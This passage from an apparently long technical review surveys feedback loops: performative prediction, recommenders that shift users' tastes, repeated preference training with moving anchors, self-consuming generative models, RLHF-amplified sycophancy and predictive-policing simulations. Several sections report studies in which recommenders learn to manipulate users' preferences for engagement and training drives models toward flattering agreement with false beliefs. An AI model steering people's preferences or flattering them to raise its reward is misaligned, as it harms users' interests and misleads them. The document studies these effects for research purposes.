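Linear growth makes a cap possible but doesn't guarantee one. Both oracles degenerated at every growth rate tested because they kept serving old favourites. Thompson sampling stopped degenerating only with linear growth. Random choice and the upper-confidence rule appeared to stop with square-root growth as well. That can't last for random choice, because the number of times it has shown each of the oldest items is about 130 by step 10,000 and keeps rising.

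Jiang and colleagues allow an "item" to be a whole category, such as a kind of news. A video platform gets new videos every minute but new subjects far more slowly. This is also a practical difficulty if people are interested in subjects rather than particular videos, because the pool of subjects hardly grows.

### Boredom and other brakes

All of this depends on interests that reinforce themselves. The appendix to the same paper gives a simple linear rule, $\mu_{t+1}=(1+k)\mu_t+b$, under which they don't always do so. If $k>0$, interest moves away from $-b/k$ without limit, unless it starts exactly there. If $k$ is between −2 and 0, interest settles at $-b/k$ wherever it began. Boredom acts like a negative $k$, because another showing adds less when the user is already more interested. With $k=-0.1$ and $b=0.2$, interest settles at 2.

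*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) objects that unbounded interest in one kind of content is an implausible prediction. This objection is partly about the scale used to measure interest. Jiang and colleagues point out that their results also hold on a bounded scale, where an "infinite" interest is one at the very end of the scale, and in their simulation it means a click every time. But Curmei and colleagues also doubt that real people end up consuming a single type of content almost exclusively, and changing the scale doesn't address that doubt.

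Their own models start from three findings in psychology. People tend to like things more simply from being exposed to them, they turn towards what pleasantly surprises them and away from what disappoints them, and their enjoyment drifts back to a baseline. There is evidence that enjoyment can both grow and decline with exposure. In one experiment they cite, each extra exposure to a product shape raised its rating by 0.2 points out of 7. In another, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into the song.

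Curmei and colleagues prove that under any mixture of the three effects, preferences stay bounded whatever the system recommends. In the surprise model, users even get bored with a recommender that always shows the top item. Their expectations rise until one showing is slightly disappointing, and their interest then spirals down almost to nothing before something else appeals to them. Curmei and colleagues know of no evidence for such swings in real people, and regard them as a prediction to test.

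Even when preferences are bounded, the system can determine where they end up. In the mere-exposure model, each showing moves the user's preferences a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards the item. If the fraction is 10%, twenty showings of one item cover 88% of the original distance. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) describes a similar finite effect on opinions between −1 and 1. If the recommendations and the user's original opinion carry equal weight, and 5% of recommendations go against the prevailing side, the long-run gap between users steered one way and users steered the other is 0.9, nearly half the scale.

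Other models include satiation directly. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020), the reward from an item falls with repetition and recovers when the item is rested, which gives a system that seeks engagement a reason to rotate its items. The simulator in *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) moves a user's tastes a fifth of the way towards each clicked item, but the user gets bored with a category once it makes up five of the last ten clicks. A recommender could avoid that by keeping the category to four in ten. Boredom therefore rules out the most extreme outcome, but a system can still change people's tastes considerably.

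### Performative prediction: when retraining settles

The stable values in these models raise a more general question: when does repeated retraining settle down, and is the place where it settles any good? Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when an institution deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. The institution then retrains on those data, choosing the next parameters to minimise a loss $\ell$:

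$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Suppose people left to themselves would watch a certain kind of video for one hour a week. The platform promotes videos in line with its forecast, and each forecast hour adds $\varepsilon$ hours of actual viewing. If the loss is the squared error, the best new forecast is simply the average viewing time, so

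$$\theta_{t+1}=1+\varepsilon\,\theta_t$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 and a first forecast of 1 hour a week, the forecasts run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and settle at 2. At that point the forecast is exactly right and retraining changes nothing, but people watch twice as much as they would have if the forecasts had not affected them. Someone monitoring only the forecast error would see it fall from half an hour to zero and miss this change. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.9 the forecasts settle at 10. With $\varepsilon$ = 1.1 they never settle, and they reach 64 hours a week after twenty rounds, though the assumption of a constant effect would surely have failed by then.

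The general condition for convergence compares two strengths. Perdomo and colleagues call the data $\varepsilon$-sensitive if a change of one unit in the parameters shifts the distribution by at most $\varepsilon$, measured as the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. They also require the gradient of the loss to change at a rate of at most $\beta$ (smoothness), and the loss to curve upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$ (strong convexity). Each round of retraining then changes the parameters by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times as much as the round before. Retraining is therefore sure to converge to a single stable point if

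$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

For the squared error, $\beta=\gamma$, so the condition becomes $\varepsilon<1$, as in the example. Perdomo and colleagues show that every part of the condition is needed by constructing a failure for each one. A sudden response can leave no stable point at all. If the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

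### Stable, optimal and harmless

A stable point is the best model for the data it produces itself. An optimal point has the lowest loss of all models when each is judged on its own data:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\ell(Z;\theta)\qquad\qquad \theta_{PO}=\arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\ell(Z;\theta)$$

In the viewing example the two coincide at 2, provided that the random scatter in viewing time stays the same. They differ in an example from Perdomo and colleagues, in which forecasting a coin flip changes the coin's bias. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time undisturbed, and its chance of heads rises by a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which is correct. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Its squared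 error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggerated forecast adds.

So the "optimal" model in this theory is the one that makes people easiest to predict, which may require changing their behavior more than a stable model does. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the optimal and stable models are close together when the data are not very sensitive to the model and the loss function is strongly convex. Under either model, people may still behave quite differently from how they would have on their own.

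In the viewing example, Hardt's penalty on large predictions, here $\lambda\theta^2$, changes the rule to $\theta_{t+1}=(1+\varepsilon\theta_t)/(1+\lambda)$. With $\varepsilon$ = 1.5 and $\lambda$ = 1, the forecasts settle at 2 instead of growing without limit, but actual viewing settles at 4, twice the forecast. Hardt also gives a way to recover the undisturbed level of viewing from the unpenalised forecasts. If these are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, the second change divided by the first gives $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, and 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 gives an undisturbed level of 1. An auditor with three successive versions of a model could do this calculation, as long as neither the platform's influence nor people's underlying habits changed in the meantime.

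### From single predictions to sequences of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a sequence of decisions. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let the deployed policy alter both the rewards and how one situation leads to the next. They prove that repeated retraining with a suitable penalty converges to a stable policy if the environment responds mildly enough. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment respond over several deployments instead of at once, which is more like how habits form. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that all such methods aim for stable policies, which may be suboptimal, and looks for the optimal one instead.

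The mildness assumption is hard to check, and Mandal (2026) studies what can be guaranteed without it in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*. In this setting, the system picks a policy at random from a mixture for each episode. A learning algorithm can always find a mixture that is locally stable, however abruptly the environment responds. Local stability means that no alternative looks better when situations are weighted by how often the current policies reach them. Global stability means that no alternative would earn more in the environments those policies create, including in situations they seldom reach. Mandal gives an example in which a mixture is perfectly locally stable, but every mixture falls short of global stability by a fixed margin. A policy can look unbeatable on the cases it produces because it produces so few of the others, which is the same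 problem selective labels caused for the lender.

### Systems that gain by changing people

Four of the five recommenders that Jiang and colleagues simulated pick items without regard to how interests will drift, so the drift is a side effect. The optimal oracle aims for the drift, but only because the researchers gave it each item's $\delta$. A system trained on later results can learn to change people without being given this information, because changing them improves those results.

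Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, note that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Training the system only on immediate results may not prevent the second. The researchers tested this with a game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next move. A learner trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate, and ordinary learners rarely did. But when the researchers trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, cooperation often became common. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better on later moves, so the selection step favoured them. Even without selection, a standard method called Q-learning settled into cooperation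 in three of five runs.

They then tried the same selection step in a toy news recommender. It raised accuracy sooner but shifted users' interests faster and further. Among systems of equal accuracy, those trained with selection produced more shift only when they were right more than 60% of the time. Some shift was inevitable because every article shown increased interest in its topic, so the finding concerns only the additional shift. Rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier moves, nearly eliminated the problem in the game but did not work well in the news recommender. A company that tests several versions of a product for a week and keeps the most engaging one is doing much the same selection by hand.

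When a recommender plans ahead, its incentive to change users' preferences becomes explicit. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a Q-learning recommender learned to alter its simulated users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues measured the gain from doing so. Their simulated users chose less randomly when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could gain by shifting users toward those tastes. They compared a greedy recommender with one trained for long-run engagement, and scored the users' choices in three ways.

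| Total score of the chosen items, judged by | Greedy | Long-run | Long-run with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences users would have had under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run system got the most engagement by giving people things that their earlier selves would have found worthless. The penalised version was trained on all three scores at once, so its better results in the lower rows are expected. The more informative result is that it got about 30% less engagement than the long-run system. The researchers designed the environment so that manipulation would increase engagement, and they say that real settings may differ. Their third measure also treats random recommendations as roughly neutral, but *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*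 (2022) describes a proof that even randomly chosen content polarises a population if people lean towards content that fits their existing opinions.

Measures other than engagement can also reward such steering. Curmei and colleagues tested a recommender that pushed users' tastes further in whichever direction they had last moved. It beat the standard method on both engagement and diversity of content because it kept users' tastes changing.

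When a system can change what people want, it is hard even in principle to decide which of their preferences should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his present preferences, and each one after that scores +100 by his new ones. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, the total becomes positive at the third showing. Judging everything by his initial preferences avoids this, but if Bob already believes the theories when the system first learns his tastes, it will keep showing them to him. The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either rewards unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

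Fitting a reward model once and training against it resembles the second objective, which risks locking in old preferences. Refitting it every round, as in repeated preference training, moves towards the first. The strength of the incentive to change people's preferences depends on how far into the future training counts rewards. A policy rewarded only for its current answer gets no credit for changing what annotators or users will prefer next month, though selection among successive versions could still favour policies that do so.

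## Theory: what repeated preference training converges to

Even if a policy is not rewarded for changing people, repeated training can move it far from where it started. How far depends mainly on the anchor model. One round, solved exactly, multiplies the anchor model's probability for each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to rescaling. If flattering answers all score higher than plain ones by the same amount, the round therefore multiplies the anchor model's odds of flattery by a constant.

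Suppose that the constant is 1.5 and the odds start even. With a fixed anchor, the odds are still 1.5 after ten rounds, a 60% share for flattery. With an anchor replaced each round, they are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, a share of 98%. In general, after $t$ rounds with a moving anchor,

$$\pi_t(y \mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\,t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) states that $K$ rounds with a moving anchor give the same policy as one round from the original model with $\beta$ divided by $K$. Ten cautious rounds therefore have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

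The formula assumes a fixed reward. If flattery scored well only because of an error in the reward model, refitting that model on fresh comparisons may remove the advantage and stop the growth. Refitting won't help if annotators really do prefer flattery, because they will favor it in each new round of comparisons.

A moving anchor also carries errors from one round into the next. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that when noisy preferences push one round's policy off course, the next round uses that policy as its anchor. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), DPO runs that restarted from the initial model each cycle and used it as the anchor showed no trait amplification (growth of a tendency from one round to the next).

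### Why developers move the anchor anyway

A fixed anchor also has a drawback. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the starting model gives a best answer at least one time in six, yet a basic training algorithm takes exponentially many steps to learn to give it reliably. The algorithm changes an answer's score inside the model in proportion to how often the model gives that answer. A common answer with a reward of 0.9 can therefore gain probability faster than a rarer one with a reward of 1. The average reward rises while the best answer almost disappears, and then progress stalls for a very long time.

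A strong penalty for leaving the original model would prevent this, but it would also keep the policy close to where it began. A penalty weak enough to allow real improvement acts too late. Moving the anchor lets developers use a strong penalty in every round and still travel far over many rounds. If each round reaches its exact solution, the shortfall from the best possible average reward after $t$ rounds is at most

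$$\frac{\beta\,\log C}{t}$$

where $C$ is the average number of tries the original model needs to produce a best answer. With $C=6$, $\beta=1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is below 0.1 after 18 rounds. Huang and colleagues prove a similar bound for rounds that come close enough to the exact solution.

Their argument treats the reward as the goal, which may be reasonable when a program can check the answers. But when the reward comes from a model that scores flattery too highly, the same theorem guarantees that the trained model will quickly become more flattering.

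### Anchors in between

Developers can also blend the two. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study an anchor proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_0^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the latest policy. If the reward never changes, the logarithm of the odds settles at one round's gain divided by $1-\alpha$. For the flattery example, that gives:

| Weight on the latest policy ($\alpha$) | Long-run odds on flattery | Long-run share |
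|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed anchor) | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 58 | 98% |
| 1 (fully moving anchor) | no limit | 100% |

An anchor with 90% weight on the latest policy thus eventually brings training to the point that a fully moving anchor reaches in ten rounds, but no further.

Chen and colleagues study a method related to DPO that learns directly from win rates. They prove that with $\alpha=1$, the policy converges to giving only the top-ranked answer if people's preferences follow a consistent ranking in which an answer does better against lower-ranked rivals. They also ran the equations, without training a language model, on 4,924 such rankings of four responses each, which they built from human ratings. As $\alpha$ approached 1, nearly all the probability went to one response.

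Preferences can also run in a circle, for instance when annotators weigh accuracy, brevity and warmth differently from pair to pair. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A fully moving anchor then makes the policy circle among the three answers without settling. A blended anchor can fail too if the updates are strong. The even split is unstable when

$$\alpha^2+\frac{(a\lambda/\beta)^2}{3}>1$$

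where $a$ is the winning margin over 50% and $\lambda$ is the share of candidate answers that come from the latest policy. With $a=0.2$, $\alpha=0.9$ and all candidates from the latest policy, this happens once $\beta$ falls below about 0.26. A Bradley-Terry reward model can't represent such a circle, since its scores always form a ranking, but Chen and colleagues find similar dynamics in DPO.

### Retraining on the outputs that users pick

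A loop can behave like a moving anchor without having an anchor model at all. The image generator Midjourney gives users four images per prompt, and the training dataset JourneyDB contains only images that users chose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model this kind of selection. The current model $p_t$ produces $K$ outputs, a user picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. If the training is perfect, then

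$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,H_t(x),\qquad H_t(x)=K\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+R\,e^{-r(x)}}\right]$$

where $R$ is the total of $e^{r}$ over the $K-1$ rival outputs, so the fraction is the chance that the user picks $x$. Since $H_t$ is always below $K$, no output can become more than $K$ times as likely in one round. For large $K$, the factor approaches $e^{r(x)}$ divided by its average. So $t$ rounds of picking amount to one round of preference training with $\beta=1/t$, although the model never sees a score or a rejected output.

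If preferences stay fixed, the model converges to producing only the highest-scoring outputs the original model could produce, in their original proportions. Each round raises the average of $e^r$ by an amount at least proportional to its variance, so improvement stops only when all remaining outputs score the same.

An apparently neutral selection rule can also narrow the range of a model's outputs. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image model on pictures that a classifier recognised with confidence, regardless of which object they showed. The classifier was more confident about some kinds of object than others, and the mix of objects in the model's output became steadily more uneven.

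### A 52% preference over a hundred rounds

The arithmetic is simple when users choose between pairs. Suppose a model writes in two styles, and the favoured one wins 52% of the pairs that contain both. If its share is $a$, a pair contains both styles with probability $2a(1-a)$, and a pair in a single style leaves the user no choice between styles. The favoured style's share of the picks, and so of the next model's outputs, is

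$$a_{t+1}=a_t+0.04\,a_t(1-a_t)$$

The share starts at 50% and rises to 51% after one round, 60% after ten, 88% after fifty and 98% after a hundred. By then, a preference that most users would hardly notice has almost eliminated the other style.

Now let 10% of each round's training examples be reference data, split evenly between the styles. The update becomes

$$a_{t+1}=0.1\times 0.5+0.9\,\big[a_t+0.04\,a_t(1-a_t)\big]$$

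and the share settles near 59%, wherever it started. The same calculation for other amounts of reference data, and for a stronger preference, gives these long-run shares:

| Reference data in each round | Favoured style wins 52% | Favoured style wins 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 89% | 99% |
| 5% | 67% | 94% |
| 10% | 59% | 88% |
| 50% | 51% | 60% |

A little reference data does much to counter a weak preference but much less to counter a strong one. It also holds back improvements that users have good reason to prefer, because the calculation treats a better style the same as a merely pleasing one.

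Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can move from the reference data, but only when that data makes up more than $(K-1)/K$ of each round, where $K$ is the number of outputs users choose among. The threshold is one-half for two outputs and three-quarters for four. In their experiment with the classifier's confidence, using two-thirds reference data kept the mix of objects roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

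All of this applies to outside examples that the model learns to imitate. Outside answers used only in comparisons do less to slow the spread of the favoured style. With two styles, the win rate between them doesn't depend on who wrote the answers, so in Chen and colleagues' model these outside answers don't slow the spread at all. The public comparisons that Meta kept in Llama 2's preference data could stabilise its reward model, but they gave the policy no examples to imitate.

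### When users' tastes follow the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add the possibility that people come to like what they are shown. They describe each output by a list of features $\varphi(x)$ and users' tastes by a list of weights $w_t$. The score of an output is the match between the two, $\langle w_t,\varphi(x)\rangle$, and a number $\tau$ sets how sharply choices respond to scores. Write $\rho$ for the share of reference data, $\bar\varphi$ for the average features of the model's outputs and $b$ for the speed at which tastes adapt. Then

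$$p_{t+1}(x)=\rho\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)+(1-\rho)\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

$$w_{t+1}=(1-b)\,w_t+b\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

Without reference data, training can end with the model producing only one output, and this could be any output. Users then like exactly that output's features, and nothing moves the model or their preferences away from this state. With fixed preferences, the model converges to the highest-scoring outputs, but when preferences change with the model's outputs, the result also depends on where the model started.

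For example, suppose that the two styles have no features in common and that $\tau=1$, so that users wholly devoted to one style pick it 73% of the time. At first, the model writes 80% of its answers in style A, but users slightly prefer B and pick it 52% of the time. B would eventually take over if their tastes never changed. But if their tastes move a tenth of the way towards the model's average output each round, they prefer A after two rounds, and A then takes over. Users end up satisfied with the model because its early output changed their tastes.

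Wei and colleagues prove that an output takes over if the model and its users both start close enough to it. For outputs with unrelated features, "close enough" means the model already produces it at least 87.5% of the time. The theorem covers the last stage of a takeover and is little help in predicting which output will take over from an even start.

With enough reference data, there is only one end state, and the system reaches it from any starting point. The sufficient condition in the theorem is

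$$(1-\rho)(L_p+2L_w)<1,\qquad L_p=2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}),\quad L_w=2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

Even when users barely care which output they get, $L_p$ is about 6, so more than 83% of each round must be reference data. (A proof in the appendix supports an $L_p$ half as large, which would lower this to 67%.) The requirement climbs very fast as choices get sharper. In the two-style example with pairs and evenly split reference data, one can work out the exact amount at which the rival end states vanish, which is $\tau/(4+\tau)$:

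| How often devoted users pick their style | Reference data that is enough in the two-style example | Reference data that the theorem asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2% | 87% |
| 73% | 20% | 99.7% |
| 99.3% | 56% | all but one example in ten billion |

The theorem's condition is therefore no use as a practical guide, although its qualitative conclusion still holds in the example. Below the exact threshold, reference data makes the outcome less extreme, but the outcome still depends on the starting point. With 10% reference data and devoted users who pick their style 73% of the time, style A ends at either 87% or 13%, depending on where it started.

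The bottom row of the table uses the value of $\tau$ from Wei and colleagues' main experiments. They retrained an image model for 20 rounds, using a classifier and a formula to simulate users. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95%. Cats came to dominate instead when the users initially preferred cats. With 90% reference data, all ten kinds of image kept nearly equal shares in both cases. The theorem doesn't explain that result, because 90% is far below the share of reference data it requires at this value of $\tau$.

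These runs also provide little evidence about changing tastes. The simulated tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model per round, so after 20 rounds they still kept 82% of their original weight. The model began with an even mix, and the users' initial preference decided the winner, much as it would have with fixed tastes. In an extra test where tastes adapted faster, airplanes took over more slowly because the users' tastes first moved towards the model's even mix.

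The experiments show that the content of the reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four rarer kinds of image to keep a share of at least 8%. Evenly mixed reference data achieved this when it made up 80% of each round, but not at 50%. Reference data consisting almost entirely of the four rare kinds succeeded at 33%, for about two-thirds of the cost of the 80% even mix. To target reference data this way, a developer has to know in advance what is at risk of disappearing.

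### Pairs that no longer show a contrast

As one style takes over, the comparisons also become less informative. When flattering and plain answers are equally common, half of all random pairs contain one of each. When flattering answers have a 98% share, only $2\times 0.98\times 0.02$, or about 4%, do. From the other 96%, the developer can learn which flattering answers people prefer, but not whether they would rather have a plain one. The developer therefore learns little about the rare style, much as police learn little about a district they don't patrol.

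Measuring a win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,500 pairs that contain both styles. When the two styles are equally common, the developer needs 5,000 random pairs to get that many. When one style has a 98% share, the developer needs about 64,000. The loop would also be slow to reverse. If tastes changed and the rare style began to win 52% of the time, the dominant share would fall from 98% to 97.9% in the next round and take about a hundred rounds to return to 50%.

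The patrol urn slowed down because old records diluted each new one. Here each model replaces the last, as in forecasting software that discards old records, so the odds of the favoured style grow by about 4% every round and rise tenfold in under 60 rounds. Developers can slow the loop in the same way as the urn by pooling the original data with the picks from all the rounds so far, in equal batches, and training each model on the whole pool. The favoured style then reaches only about 54% after a hundred rounds instead of 98%.

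Developers have a further advantage over police departments because they can sample from a saved copy of the original model, whereas nobody can go back and patrol last year's streets. The saved copy still writes in both styles, and half of the pairs drawn from it will contain one answer in each. Developers can also prompt the current model for the rare style. However, the people who judge these revived answers will apply their current tastes, and none of these methods can recover an output that the original model never produced.

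### When preference training increases sycophancy

Sycophancy may be the most important case of a trait that the reward favours by mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition for one round of training to increase it. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $p$ be the chance that the anchor model agrees with it, let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing answers, and let $m_0$ be the same average over its correcting answers. Training changes the chance of agreement by

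$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore grows exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the change small when the model nearly always corrects the error already.

When the penalty $\beta$ is large, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers score higher on average. When $\beta$ is small, a few very high scores can determine whether the condition holds. Suppose that all correcting answers score 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 4, so agreeing answers average 0.4. With $\beta=4$, one round reduces agreement from 50% to 48%.

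Shapira and colleagues analyse a single round, but their formula also applies to later rounds, because a moving anchor divides $\beta$ by the number of rounds. Agreement returns to about 50% after two rounds, then rises to 58% after three, 70% after four and 99% after ten. A developer who tested for sycophancy after the first round would have concluded that the training reduced it. With a fixed anchor, agreement would have stayed at 48%, its level after the first round.

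The reward is learned from comparisons, and only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer can separate the two groups. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing them in such pairs is positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most of these comparisons and still score lower on average. For example, if they win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% overall, yet the average log-odds is slightly negative.

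To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. This is good evidence that the scores predict whether a single step of selection will increase or reduce sycophancy, but it doesn't show how fast the effect would build up over rounds of training.

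They also derive a remedy: subtract a penalty of $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of agreeing answers whenever $m_1 > m_0$. The resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the anchor model. With a moving anchor, developers would have to apply the penalty in every round, because any increase in sycophancy they allow becomes part of the next baseline. The penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training.

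They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the mistaken belief. If so, feedback from a chatbot's users would produce more sycophancy than feedback from independent annotators. This conjecture has not yet been tested.

### When several models share data

So far, each model has learned only from its own outputs and from reference data. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) consider two models that also train on each other's outputs, and prove that the pair converges if both use enough real data. But training one model on more of the outputs that its users picked can then make it worse by those users' own standard.

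Their worked example has a flaw: its numbers give a balance point with this property, but repeated retraining would swing ever further away from that point. Slightly different numbers avoid the problem. Suppose users of the first model want more of feature 1 and don't care about feature 2. Their picks push the first model by $(1,-1)$, and apart from that push it copies the second model. The second model responds to the first according to a matrix $W$:

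$$\theta_{t+1}=W\theta_t+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}-0.7&0.5\\0.5&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

Starting from zero, the first round raises feature 1 to 1, as the users wanted. But it also lowers feature 2, and the second model feeds part of that change back into feature 1, which eventually settles at −0.77. Without any picks, feature 1 would have stayed at zero.

Zhang and colleagues also trained two image models, one with simulated users who preferred warm colours and one with users who preferred cool colours. They raised the share of user-picked images in the first model's training data from 50% to 60%. This made the first model's images suit its own users better when at most 30% of its synthetic images came from the other model, but less well in the setting where it drew most heavily on that model. The decline has a more ordinary explanation than the matrix example,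 since the added picks included images that the other model had learned to make for people with opposite tastes. Adding them also cut the share of real data from 50% to 40%, so two things changed at once.

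## Simulations of policing, lending and recommendation built on real data

How much these loops matter in practice depends on quantities that theory does not specify, such as how uneven police records are initially or how much a loan changes a credit score. Researchers have taken some of these quantities from arrest records, crime surveys, credit files and film ratings, and simulated the rest.

### Drug crime in Oakland

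The crime rates in the Oakland urns came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which compares police records of drug crime with an estimate that doesn't depend on the police. Lum and Isaac combined a 2011 national survey of drug use with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the census, to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square of the city. Estimated drug use per head was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

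Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the drug records and recorded which squares it would have flagged for extra patrols on each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups.

The disparity in that result comes entirely from the data the algorithm started with, because the forecasts never changed the records. Lum and Isaac introduced a feedback loop only in a second run, where they added 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the targeted squares.

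The 20% is an assumption, and it may also limit the loop. If the forecast were a plain average of past records, the forecast for a square that always got patrols would settle at 20% too high. The urn model had no such limit, because a district without patrols recorded no crime. PredPol's formula also responds to clusters of recent crimes, so its forecasts could rise by more than 20%. Still, this run is better evidence that patrols can amplify a bias than that they produce a runaway loop.

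PredPol has said that it uses neither drug offences nor arrests in its predictions, and The Markup (2021), an investigative technology news organisation, points out that the study did not use the company's actual predictions. Lum replied to such objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), explaining that the Oakland records included reported incidents as well as arrests, and that the researchers chose drug crime because they could compare the records with an independent survey.

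Critics also objected that people don't always take drugs at home, where the estimate places them. Lum answered that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes, and that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession rather than dealing. Street dealing could explain part of the gap between records and estimates, but probably not a 200-fold difference. A bigger limitation is that drug possession has no victim to call the police, so records of it depend far more on where officers go than burglary records do.

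### Victims' reports in Bogotá

In the urn model, residents' reports kept patrols close to the right split, but that result depended on people everywhere reporting crime at the same rate. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, examined what happens when reporting rates differ. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá's 19 urban districts, covering the first half of 2014. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of a crime, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported it.

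Since nobody has a record of unreported crimes, the researchers generated six years of artificial crime to match the survey, using the kind of aftershock process that PredPol assumes. They deleted crimes at random until each district kept only its reported share. They trained one forecasting model on all the crimes and another on the reported ones, and used each to pick 50 hot spots a day from a grid of one-kilometre squares.

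The model trained on all crimes picked about the right number of hot spots in every district. The model trained on reports gave Usaquén, where 13% of victims report, only 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had, and gave Kennedy, where 28% report, 126.1%. A twofold difference in reporting became a sixfold difference in coverage. The cut-off probably causes this, because only the top 50 squares count and a moderate undercount can push a square off the list. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with low reporting, a square needed on average 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot.

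A simple moving average of past crimes gave similar results, so the problem lies mainly in the data, not the forecasting method. The errors didn't follow differences in wealth either, since Usaquén is one of the city's wealthiest districts.

Akpinar and colleagues also tried dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This roughly restored the number of hot spots in many districts, but often in the wrong squares. The correction raises the forecast for every square in a district by the same factor, including squares that stood out only because their victims happened to report. A better correction would need a separate survey for each of several hundred squares.

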